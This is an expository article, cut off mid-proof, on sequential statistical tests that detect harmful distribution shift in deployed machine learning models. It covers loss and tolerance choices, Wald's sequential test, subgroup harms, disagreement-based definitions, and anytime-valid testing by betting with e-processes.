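# Sequential tests for harmful distribution shift

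## Background: deployed models, changing data and statistical tests

A sequential test for harmful distribution shift is a statistical procedure that monitors a machine learning model after its release. It raises an alarm once there is good evidence that changes in the data have made the model worse by more than its users will accept. A "distribution shift" is a difference between the data on which people assessed a model and the data it later receives. "Sequential" means that users can check the result after every new observation, and stop or continue, without losing the test's guarantee about false alarms.

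A change in how a hospital works may or may not make a model worse, which is why these tests look for harmful shifts. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a model that predicts whether a patient on a general medicine ward will die in hospital within two weeks, and ran it on past records from seven Toronto hospitals as if it had been in use. In February 2015, two of these hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. The researchers found no shift in the data, even though the model takes laboratory results as inputs. At a third hospital, the number of BNP and D-dimer tests changed (doctors order these for suspected heart failure and blood clots, respectively), and the model got worse: its AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. AUROC is the probability that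 the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's overall AUROC for respiratory patients was 0.82.

An obvious change can also do very little. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, followed a classifier through 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that compared new images and outputs with old ones picked up the first wave, with some delay. The classifier's average AUROC barely moved. (An average over 14 diagnoses can hide a drop in one of them, so "no harm" here means no harm on average.)

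Engineers who get alarms for every such change soon stop reading them. In the interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), the most common complaint was about alerts that fired while the model was performing adequately. "People [were] getting bombed with these alerts," one engineer said. Teams silenced the alerts, at the risk of missing a real drop in performance. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) still listed alert fatigue among the open problems.

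In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) deliberately triggered alarms with changes that did not affect a model's outputs. In two public chest X-ray classifiers, they altered the 1,024 numbers from which the last layer computes its answers, but only in directions that have no effect on those answers. Every output stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

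Doing without alarms is no better. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* calculates the effect of using a sepsis model from 2008–2010 in an intensive care unit in 2017–2019. Per 100 new patients, the model misses one more of the 11 who have sepsis and wrongly flags seven more of the 89 who do not, compared with its performance in 2008–2010. Detecting such a decline requires monitoring. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

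### Loss, risk and labels

To test whether a model has become worse, one needs a number for how bad it is. Write $X$ for an input, such as a patient's record, and $f(X)$ for the model's output. The label $Y$ is the true answer, such as whether the patient really had sepsis. The loss $\ell(f(X),Y)$ is a number that scores how bad that one output was, and here it always lies between 0 and 1. The risk is the expected loss of the model on a given distribution $P$ of data:

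$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right].$$

The source is the distribution on which the developers assessed the model, and the target is the distribution in deployment. A monitor compares the model's risk on the target with its risk on the source.

In the sepsis example, the increase in risk depends heavily on the choice of loss. With the simplest loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, eight extra errors per 100 patients raise the risk by 0.08. If the hospital instead scores a missed case as 1 and a needless alert as 0.1, the risk for the same model and patients rises by only 0.017. Neither figure is the correct one, so the users have to decide how much each kind of error matters before monitoring starts.

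The risk can't be observed directly, so one estimates it by averaging the losses on a sample of labeled examples. Limiting the loss to between 0 and 1 matters for this estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that with an unbounded loss, a sample average can't bound the true risk without further assumptions, because an enormous loss might be too rare to appear in the sample and still dominate the expectation.

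### Covariate, label and concept shift

The usual classification of shifts goes by which part of the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ has moved.

- In a covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and label, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same: a hospital begins to admit younger patients, and a patient with a given record is exactly as likely to be ill as before.
- In a label shift the outcomes become more or less frequent while the inputs that go with each outcome, $P(X\mid Y)$, stay the same: flu spreads in winter, with its usual symptoms.
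- In a concept shift the relation $P(Y\mid X)$ itself changes: as *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes, a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination would badly overestimate them afterwards.

None of these types of shift is necessarily harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct a label shift in which one class falls from 70% of cases to 30%, and a model that separates the two classes well continues to do so. Real shifts also may not fit a single type. During an epidemic the number of cases rises, and mutations and partly effective vaccines may change the symptoms at the same time, in which case the shift is neither a pure covariate shift nor a pure label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore propose to ignore the type when raising alarms and consider only whether the shift is harmful or benign. A shift is harmful if it raises the risk by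 more than the tolerance, which is the increase that users have agreed to accept, and benign otherwise.

The type does matter to anyone who has no labels. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, state that covariate shift is then the only kind one can identify. The relation between inputs and labels could change completely while the inputs look just as they did. (A label shift usually disturbs the inputs too, so it leaves a trace, but the inputs alone do not reveal whether a label shift or a covariate shift left it.)

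In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If users' recorded activity drops, they may have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave. Alternatively, a faulty database join may have written zeros into the records of people who listen every day, in which case the true rate of departures has not changed. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases.

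### Hypothesis tests

A hypothesis test is a rule that uses data to choose between two claims. The null hypothesis is the claim that stands unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. In that case, statisticians reject the null and adopt the other claim, called the alternative hypothesis.

Dolin and colleagues distinguish two null hypotheses that are easily confused in monitoring: that the data distribution is unchanged, and that the model's performance has fallen by no more than an agreed amount. In the Mississauga X-rays, the data had changed but average performance had not, so an alarm from a test of the first hypothesis was correct, while an alarm from a test of the second would have been false.

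A test raises a false alarm when it rejects a true null hypothesis, and it misses an alarm when it fails to reject a false one. The designer picks a significance level, commonly 5%, which is the maximum allowed probability of a false alarm. The power of the test is the probability that it raises an alarm when the alternative is true.

A problem from the Second World War illustrates these quantities. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture on the origins of sequential testing, the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. The standard advice was to fire them in pairs, say 1,000 times, and to declare A better if it won more than 53% of the rounds, B better if A won fewer than 47%, and neither better otherwise. If the designs were equal, the Navy would still declare a winner about 5% of the time, which is the rule's false alarm rate.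 If A's true chance of winning a round were 55%, the Navy would declare A better about 89% of the time, but if it were 52%, only about 25% of the time.

Power depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data. For a fixed number of rounds, the two error rates cannot both be made arbitrarily small, because a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. If a monitor with low power raises no alarm, that is weak evidence that the data have not changed. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, their detector crossed the usual 5% threshold at a 40% increase with 4,000 images, but never crossed it with 500.

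### Wald's sequential test

The Navy's rule is a fixed-sample test, in which one chooses the number of observations in advance and draws the conclusion at the end. Captain Garret L. Schuyler objected that this "may prove wasteful", since an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds which design was better. Applying the rule after every round does not solve this, because each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, who worked in a wartime statistics group at Columbia University, could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald published his solution, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945.

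Wald's test needs two fully specified distributions, $f_0$ for the null hypothesis and $f_1$ for the alternative. After $m$ observations $z_1,\dots,z_m$ one computes how much more probable the data are under $f_1$ than under $f_0$:

$$L_m=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f_1(z_i)}{f_0(z_i)}.$$

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the designs are equal, and the alternative is that A wins 55% of rounds. Each win for A multiplies $L$ by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each loss by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. For a false alarm probability $\alpha$ and a missed alarm probability $\beta$, the tester rejects the null when $L$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, accepts it when $L$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise fires another round. If $\alpha$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 10%, these thresholds are 18 and about 0.105.

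By Wald's approximations, the sequential test ends after about 400 rounds on average if the designs are equal and about 470 if A wins 55%, while a fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs about 850. In 1948, Wald and fellow statistician Jacob Wolfowitz proved that for two fully specified hypotheses, no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

Wald's test does not carry over to a deployed model, because nobody can write down $f_0$ and $f_1$. Countless distributions of data fit each hypothesis, whether it is that the risk has risen by more than the tolerance or that it has not. Extensions of the test to such broad hypotheses exist, but Podkopaev and Ramdas note that they still require knowledge of how the test statistic behaves under each hypothesis. The source risk, which is the baseline for the comparison, is also only an estimate from a finite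 sample. The target may also keep drifting, so that no single distribution describes it.

Wald's test comes close to fitting when every loss is 0 or 1 and the error rate is constant. The losses then behave like flips of a biased coin, and one could test an error rate of 5% against one of 10% just as the Navy might have tested its projectiles. This no longer works if losses can take values in between or the error rate changes. Even in the special case, Wald's test stops when it accepts the null, whereas the users of a model that is working well want the monitoring to continue.

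### Who supplies the labels, and when

Computing a loss requires a label, and in deployment labels are often late, expensive or missing. Some become available on their own after a delay. Leest and colleagues give three examples: a bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, customer departures show up after a period of inactivity, and loan defaults come months after the decision to lend. A monitor that uses such labels can be valid and still measure how the model performed months ago rather than how it performs now.

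Other labels cost money. Few hospitals can pay a radiologist to reread every X-ray, so they can realistically label only a small sample. Software can produce labels more cheaply, for instance by extracting diagnoses from clinical notes, but Kore and colleagues warn that the shift may also affect the software. In their example, clinicians write more negatively about obese patients, so a rise in the number of such patients could distort the automatic labels that the monitor relies on.

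Some labels arrive late or never. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) mentions models that predict events far in the future, whose labels aren't known until then. A lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

One can still monitor the model's outputs in that situation, but a change in them can be hard to interpret. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model around the start of the pandemic. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. But the hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and more alerts may have been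 the right response. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the counts can't show whether the additional alerts were warranted.

Which tests can be used therefore depends on how many outputs are labeled. If labels arrive for most outputs, even late, a test can use the losses directly. If the budget covers labels for only a few, the test needs a rule for selecting which outputs to label and has to correct for that selection. If there are no labels, the test has to use a proxy for the true loss that can be computed without them, along with an assumption about how the proxy relates to the loss.

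Leest and colleagues measured the error that a wrong assumption can cause in the streaming example. They estimated the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) by importance weighting, which gives more weight to old labeled examples that resemble the new data. When users had become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When a faulty join had produced an apparent drop in activity, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed.

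## What makes a shift harmful

A monitor can test either of the two null hypotheses that Dolin and colleagues distinguish. Write $P_S$ and $P_T$ for the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source and in the target, and $R_S$ and $R_T$ for the model's risk on each. The no-change null is

$$P_T=P_S.$$

The no-harm null, as Podkopaev and Ramdas state it, is

$$R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon\ge 0$ is the tolerance. If the distribution has not changed, the risk has not changed either, so the no-harm null is true whenever the no-change null is. The converse often fails.

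*Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives an example of a shift that is easy to detect but does little harm. After a small neural network had learned to read handwritten digits, Ginsberg blacked out a square of 5 by 5 pixels in each corner of the test images. The network's accuracy on 10,000 images fell from 98.5% to 98.1%, probably because digits sit in the middle of the picture and the network had learned to ignore the corners. A crude test of the no-change null, which compared only the average brightness of ten images with the squares and ten without, detected the change in 98% of runs. The test was right to reject the null, since the images had changed, but that rejection would have been a poor reason to take the network out of service.

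### The tolerance

The no-harm null comes in three forms, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can handle all of them:

- absolute increase: $R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon$
- relative increase: $R_T\le(1+\varepsilon)R_S$
- fixed ceiling: $R_T\le c$

The absolute form suits cases where an extra error does about the same harm however good the model was originally. If each missed fracture means one more patient sent home in pain, it makes sense to limit the increase in misses itself, such as five more per 100.

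The relative form makes more sense when errors are rare. A rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5% is well within an absolute tolerance of five percentage points, yet it means five times as many errors. The relative form also helps with losses whose units mean little to most people, such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. But a small baseline is hard to estimate. With a true error rate of 0.1%, a source sample of 1,000 examples contains one error on average, and 37% of such samples contain none.

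A fixed ceiling on risk suits a contract or regulation, such as one requiring that accuracy not fall below 80%. It needs no estimate of the source risk, and the uncertainty in that estimate can be large. With 1,000 labeled source examples, Podkopaev and Ramdas had to allow about 0.025 for it, half of their tolerance of 0.05. But with a fixed ceiling, an alarm no longer implies a shift. A model that was 79% accurate from the start violates the 80% requirement although nothing has changed, while a model whose accuracy drops from 95% to 81% still meets it.

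With a tolerance of zero, any increase in risk is harmful. The 0.4-point drop in Ginsberg's digit example would count if it is not sampling noise. This still differs from the no-change null, because shifts that lower the risk or leave it unchanged are benign. But hardly any real shift leaves the risk exactly the same, and with enough labels a good test will detect a rise of any size. Zero tolerance therefore brings back many of the pointless alerts that the no-harm null was supposed to remove.

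### Benign shifts, worked through

Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate benign shifts with two artificial examples, and it is worth putting numbers on them.

In the paper's example of covariate shift, the inputs are points in the unit square. The source distribution spreads them evenly, and the target distribution concentrates them toward the origin (each coordinate follows a Beta(1,2) distribution). A point has label 1 if $x_1^2+x_2^2$ plus a little noise is at least 1/4, so the boundary between the classes is a slightly blurred quarter circle around the origin. The labeling rule stays the same, so a model that has learned the quarter circle still has the right boundary.

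Under this shift, more of the target points lie near the boundary, where noise makes labels unpredictable. With noise of variance 0.01, the best possible classifier errs on about 6% of source points and 11% of target points. This increase of about five percentage points is benign under a tolerance of ten points and borderline under a tolerance of five. The example also shows that retraining cannot repair every harmful shift, since no other model would do better on these points.

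In their label shift, the two classes form round clouds centered at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, each with variance 1 in every direction, and the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. The best classifier for the source misses $e_1=1.3\%$ of class 1 and wrongly flags $e_0=3.7\%$ of class 0. If $\pi$ is the share of class 1 in the target, the risk there is

$$R_T=\pi e_1+(1-\pi)e_0,$$

which rises from 2.1% to 3.0%. Under an absolute tolerance of five points this is nothing. Under a relative tolerance of 25% it is harmful, because the number of errors has grown by nearly half.

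The formula is linear in $\pi$, and its slope $e_1-e_0$ determines whether more of class 1 raises or lowers the error. To get a shift that raises the error substantially, Podkopaev and Ramdas move the centers of the clouds to $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so that the clouds overlap. The table gives the error rates, calculated from their formula, of the best classifier for each source distribution.

| Class 1 in the source | Error if target has 25% class 1 | 50% | 75% |
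|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 75% | 26.0% | 19.3% | 12.7% |

A classifier built on data where class 1 is rare assigns doubtful cases to class 0. It therefore misses 33% of class 1 but wrongly flags only 6% of class 0, so its error rises as the share of class 1 grows. With a tolerance of five points, the shift becomes harmful once class 1 passes about 44%. For a classifier built on balanced classes, no change in the proportions matters. Retraining the first classifier would help, unlike in the quarter-circle example, because refitting it to a target with 75% class 1 brings the error back to 12.7%.

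The appearance of a shift is as poor a guide to harm as its type. Podkopaev and Ramdas also corrupted images of handwritten digits by blurring them, adding zigzag lines or moving the digit. Moving the digit is arguably the least disturbing of these to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently pushed the network's error rate past the tolerance. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs and monitored a model that outputs a set of candidate labels, meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. Only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful, and fog did less harm when they had the model output larger sets, so harm depends on the model as well as on the data.

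### Harms that an average can hide

Suppose a model errs on 15% of patients, and its error rate then doubles to 30% in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of them. If the error rate for everyone else falls to 13.3%, the overall risk stays at 15%, so the no-harm null is true even though most people would call the shift harmful.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* with the example of a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but it could also come from a 20-point drop in a tenth of the patients. Their test, SHIFT, therefore checks whether risk has risen too much in any sufficiently large subgroup, rather than on average. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the tolerated rise in risk beforehand.

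For a subgroup $A$, they split the rise in risk into two parts. Let $Z_S(x)$ and $Z_T(x)$ be the expected loss for a patient with record $x$ in the source and in the target. Then

$$R_T(A)-R_S(A)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[Z_T-Z_S\mid A]}_{\text{outcome part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[Z_S\mid A]-\mathbb{E}_S[Z_S\mid A]}_{\text{covariate part}}.$$

The outcome part of a change in subgroup risk arises when the expected loss changes for patients with the same record, and the covariate part arises when the mix of patients within the subgroup changes. SHIFT tests separately whether either part exceeds the tolerance in any subgroup. This helps to find the cause, but it isn't quite the same as testing for a rise in subgroup risk, because SHIFT can flag a subgroup whose total risk has not changed if the two parts cancel.

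Searching through all subgroups can also mislead, because a subgroup's risk can rise when only its makeup has changed. Suppose a model makes more errors on patients over 80, but the day of admission has no effect on errors. If Monday admissions become less common, the over-80s make up more of the subgroup "over 80, or admitted on a Monday". The subgroup's risk then rises, although the model does as well as before on patients of every age. Singh and colleagues deal with this by first removing variables uncorrelated with the loss.

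A simpler option is to name a few subgroups in advance and monitor the risk of each, but this requires more data. A subgroup with a tenth of the patients supplies a tenth of the labels, and if 20 subgroups split a 5% false alarm rate equally, the test for each must have a false alarm rate of 0.25%.

In an average, a drop in small harms can also offset a rise in grave ones. Suppose a fatal mistake has a loss of 1 and a trivial one 0.01. If fatal mistakes become ten times as frequent, from 1 in 10,000 outputs to 1 in 1,000, the risk rises by 0.0009, and a drop in trivial mistakes from 20% to 11% of outputs cancels it. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow a different loss for errors on each class, which helps if the losses are not too far apart. When they are far apart, it seems better to monitor grave mistakes separately, with a loss that is 1 for those and 0 for everything else, and with a separate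 ceiling. Such a monitor will be slow, because at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the first fatal mistake appears after 1,000 labeled outputs on average.

Shifts that lower the risk are benign by definition, which is usually fine but can hide a problem. In the example of the overlapping clouds, if class 1 falls from 25% of cases to 10%, the classifier's error rate improves from 12.7% to 8.7%, while the error rate of a rule that always answers "class 0" improves from 25% to 10%. If class 1 is a disease, the model is now barely more accurate than assuming everyone is healthy, and it still misses a third of the sick. A user concerned about this should monitor the share of sick patients the model misses, or its advantage over the trivial rule.

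Finally, a shift can cause harm that the chosen loss does not measure. For example, a classifier might be right 80% of the time and report 80% confidence before a shift, then report 99% confidence afterwards with the same accuracy. Monitoring the error rate would not reveal this change, whatever the tolerance, but a doctor who relies on the stated confidence would be badly misled. A Brier score on the chosen answer, by contrast, would rise from 0.16 to about 0.20.

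### Quantiles instead of averages

One could replace the risk with a quantile of the loss, such as the level that 95% of losses do not exceed. This focuses on bad outputs and works even for losses without an upper limit, where an average can be meaningless. It is a poor choice for a loss that is always 0 or 1, because the quantile stays at 0 until the error rate passes 5% and then jumps to 1. It also doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% of losses are.

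A quantile of the loss needs no new theory if its limit $c$ is fixed in advance. Requiring at least 95% of losses to be at most $c$ is the same as requiring the probability of a loss above $c$ to be at most 5%. That probability is itself a risk with a fixed ceiling of 5%, for a new loss that equals 1 when the original loss exceeds $c$ and 0 otherwise. If $c$ must be estimated from the source, the estimate adds the same kind of uncertainty as estimating a source risk.

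### Other definitions of harm

Some researchers define harm without reference to a measured increase in risk, mostly because they have no labels from the target.

Ginsberg and colleagues start from the idea that a model works on more than the data it was trained on. They trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, and found nearly the same accuracy at every tested angle from −5 to 85. They call the inputs on which a model still works its generalization region, and consider a shift harmful if it puts a lot of probability outside that region. However, they describe the region as intractable to characterize, because it depends on the model, the data and the learning algorithm together.

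Their formal definition therefore uses disagreement. In Ginsberg's version, a shift is harmful if there is a set $G$ of at least two models that the learning algorithm could produce from source data, each with source risk at most $\alpha$, such that

$$\Pr_{x\sim P_T}(\text{two models in }G\text{ disagree on }x)>\Pr_{x\sim P_S}(\text{two models in }G\text{ disagree on }x).$$

If several models are equally good on the source but give different answers on the target, the source data give no basis for choosing which one to trust. The Detectron, the test built on this idea, trains such models deliberately.

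Extra disagreement is a good reason to worry, but it isn't the same as damage. The inequality doesn't include the deployed model, which may be the one that is right. It also has no tolerance, so any extra disagreement counts. The result depends heavily on which models are allowed. In a toy example with a curved true boundary, straight-line classifiers could not disagree about either of two shifted groups of points, quadratic ones disagreed only about the more distant group, and more flexible ones disagreed about both.

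The blacked-out corners show the same problem. One could build a network that reads digits normally but gives wrong answers when the corners are black. If $G$ includes such a network, the harmless change counts as a harmful shift. Ginsberg excludes it by restricting $G$ to models that the learning algorithm would produce, but nobody can write down that set of models.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* starts with a definition closer to the no-harm null. It defines deterioration as any increase in the model's error rate, which amounts to a tolerance of zero. Its monitor, D3M, has no target labels, so it too uses disagreement in place of error. It checks whether some other model $h$, about as good as the deployed model $f$ on the source, disagrees with $f$ more often on the target than on the source.

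Deterioration implies disagreement if the true labeling rule is unchanged and belongs to the class of allowed models, because the true rule itself can then serve as $h$. The paper offers a proof of the converse, that disagreement implies deterioration, for the case where disagreement increases by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$. Here $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between source and target (the largest difference in probability that they give to any event), and $\epsilon$ is a small error on the source. But "$f$ and $h$ disagree" is an event, so its probability can increase by at most $\kappa$, and no actual shift can meet the condition.

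A simple case shows that no better proof is available in general. Suppose $f$ is right everywhere, and $h$ is right on the source but wrong on some of the target. Disagreement then rises on the target even though $f$ makes no errors. The paper acknowledges that with very complex model classes, most shifts count as deteriorating. Disagreement is therefore a broader notion than deterioration, and is closer to a sign that the model might have become worse than to proof that it has.

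*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) defines harm in terms of outliers. Its null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample. Noninferiority trials in medicine also test whether something new is acceptably close to the old, but their null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least an agreed margin. Kamulete's test, D-SOS, gives each observation an outlier score and compares the share of each sample that scores above a threshold. It does this across many thresholds, giving more weight to higher ones. The comparison is one-sided, so a new sample with fewer outliers than the reference raises no alarm.

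Whether an excess of outliers is harmful depends on the score. If the score measures how unusual an input is, all of Ginsberg's images with black corners are outliers, and the test would probably reject even though the shift hardly affects the network. The test can also miss a harmful shift. If the hardest cases to classify lie in the densest part of the data, where two classes overlap, more of those cases would mean more errors but fewer outliers. A score tied to prediction errors brings the test closer to the no-harm null but requires labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas add that the test is meant to run once, say at the end of the year, and not continually.

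### What a user can state in advance

A hospital can declare before launch that it will accept at most two more wrong answers per 100 patients, and it can explain that limit to a doctor or a regulator. It can do the same with a ceiling on fatal mistakes, or with a minimum size and a tolerance for subgroups. It seems much harder to set a limit in advance on outliers or on how often two hypothetical networks may disagree, because neither number can be converted into a number of patients affected without further assumptions.

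Users can compute disagreement and outlier scores without labels, so these scores are candidate proxies for risk. The natural test is how reliably they rise when, and only when, risk rises. They are weaker as definitions of harm, because a shift can raise them without causing any additional errors.

The user also has to fix the loss and the tolerance before looking at the target data. Someone who has already seen an error rate of 9% can pick a tolerance that makes the shift count as either harmful or benign, and the guarantee on the false alarm rate then no longer holds.

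## Controlling false alarms when data are checked continually

Fixing the loss and the tolerance in advance does not help a user who then checks the results every day with a test meant for a single check. Podkopaev and Ramdas show this with simulated coin flips that equal 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, like the losses of a (very bad) model with an error rate of 60%. After $t$ flips with average $\bar Z_t$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_t$, an ordinary lower confidence bound for the true mean is

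$$\bar Z_t-1.28\,\frac{\hat\sigma_t}{\sqrt t}.$$

A normal random variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.28 standard deviations 10% of the time, so at any one sample size the bound lies above the true mean, giving a false alarm, in about 10% of samples. Podkopaev and Ramdas confirmed this for sizes from 20 to 1,000 by drawing new flips for each size and checking the bound once. They then generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 flips and recomputed the bound as the flips came in. The share of sequences whose bound had been above the true mean at least once quickly passed 10%.

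Even one extra look raises the false alarm probability, to about 15% for a user who looks after 500 flips and again after 1,000. A user who never stops looking is certain to get a false alarm, because the average eventually strays from the true mean by more than any fixed number of standard errors. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. The practice is still common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

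### Splitting the error budget

The obvious repair is to give each look its own, smaller false alarm probability, so that the probabilities add up to 10%. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it is valid because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If there is no last look, the shares have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two ways of splitting a budget $\delta$, giving the $i$-th look either

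$$\frac{\delta}{2^i}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 i^2}.$$

With the first split, the false alarm probability allowed at the 40th look is only 1 in 11 trillion, and the 1.28 in the formula becomes 7.4. If the user looks every 25 flips, the bound stays about 0.11 below the average however many flips arrive. With the second split, this gap is 0.061 after 1,000 flips, compared with 0.020 for a single look. Looking after every flip instead of every 25 widens the second split's gap to 0.082 on the same data.

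The correction is wasteful because it treats every look as an entirely new chance of error. The averages after 1,000 and 1,001 flips are almost identical, so if the first look raises no false alarm, the second hardly ever will. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, avoid this waste by splitting the budget over stretches of time, each longer than the last by a constant factor, with one boundary for all the looks within a stretch. If the stretches double in length, a million observations use only about 20 shares of the budget. According to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a bound that splits the budget polynomially over every step shrinks like $\sqrt{\log t/t}$, while the best possible rate is $\sqrt{\log\log t/t}$.

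### Testing by betting

Another approach does without a budget for each look, and it is easiest to explain as a game. Suppose each output of a model is either harmful (loss 1) or harmless (loss 0), and the null hypothesis is that the harm rate is at most 5%. A bettor starts with wealth 1. Before each outcome, the bettor stakes 15.8% of their current wealth on "harmful", at odds of 19 to 1, which are fair if the harm rate is exactly 5%. A harmful outcome then multiplies the bettor's wealth by 4.0 and a harmless one by 0.842. At a harm rate of $r$, the expected multiplier is

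$$4.0\,r+0.842\,(1-r).$$

At $r=0.05$ this is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and at any lower rate it is less than 1. The bettor can't expect to gain if the null is true, so high wealth is evidence against it. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

If the true rate is 20%, the expected multiplier is 1.47, but that figure owes a lot to rare lucky runs. The logarithm of wealth gives a better idea of a typical run, because it adds up from one outcome to the next. Its expected change per outcome is

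$$0.2\ln 4.0+0.8\ln 0.842\approx 0.14.$$

Since $\ln 20\approx 3.0$, the bettor needs about 3.0/0.14 ≈ 21 outcomes to reach a wealth of 20. The alarm is triggered if three of the first nine outcomes are harmful, four of the first 18, or five of the first 27. Just over half of runs end by the 18th outcome. The average is higher than the estimate of 21, at about 26, because wealth jumps past 20.

The multipliers are 0.20/0.05 and 0.80/0.95, so the bettor's wealth is the same likelihood ratio that Wald used, with 20% as the alternative. Ramdas and colleagues explain that this bet maximizes the expected growth of log wealth if the alternative is true. Unlike Wald's test, this one never stops to accept the null.

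A badly chosen bet never invalidates the test, but it can make the test useless. If the true rate is 10%, twice the limit, the bet above reduces log wealth by 0.016 per outcome on average, and the alarm may never come. A smaller bet aimed at 10% (multipliers 2.0 and 0.947) would need about 145 outcomes at that rate and about 31 at a rate of 20%. If the rate is unknown, a bettor can put half the initial wealth on each strategy. The alarm then comes by the time either half has grown 40-fold, which takes about 26 outcomes at a rate of 20% and 179 at 10%.

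The bettor can extend this hedge to infinitely many strategies, which statisticians call the method of mixtures. Alternatively, the bettor can base each bet on the outcomes so far. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, recommend larger bets when past losses have varied little, and smaller ones as time goes on. They also cap the stake at, say, half of current wealth, because a bettor who loses everything can never recover, however strong the later evidence. If monitoring must end by a fixed date, the best bets are different, and *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies that case.

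### E-processes and Ville's inequality

The bettor's wealth is an example of an e-process. This is a nonnegative score $E_0,E_1,E_2,\dots$, computed from the data so far, such that

$$\mathbb{E}[E_\tau]\le 1$$

for every distribution that the null allows and every stopping time $\tau$, meaning any rule that decides from the data so far whether to stop. The name is recent. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, put its age at roughly five years, although the mathematician Jean Ville proved the central result in 1939.

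The condition needs to cover stopping times. Suppose a score is 20 with probability 1/20 each day and 0 otherwise, independently of other days. Its expected value is 1 on any given day, but anyone who waits for a 20 is certain to see one. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) defines an e-process by its expected value at fixed times only, and this useless score would satisfy that definition. The paper's own test, in which a neural network chooses the bets, still meets the stricter condition because it multiplies the results of successive bets.

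If each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1, given what came before, no betting strategy can raise expected wealth above 1. Stopping is also a strategy, because it is the same as staking nothing from then on, so a bettor's wealth meets the condition.

Ville's inequality states that under the null,

$$\Pr\left(E_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha.$$

To prove it, pick any number $n$. Let $\tau$ be the first time the score reaches $1/\alpha$, or $n$ if it has not done so by then. Because the score is never negative,

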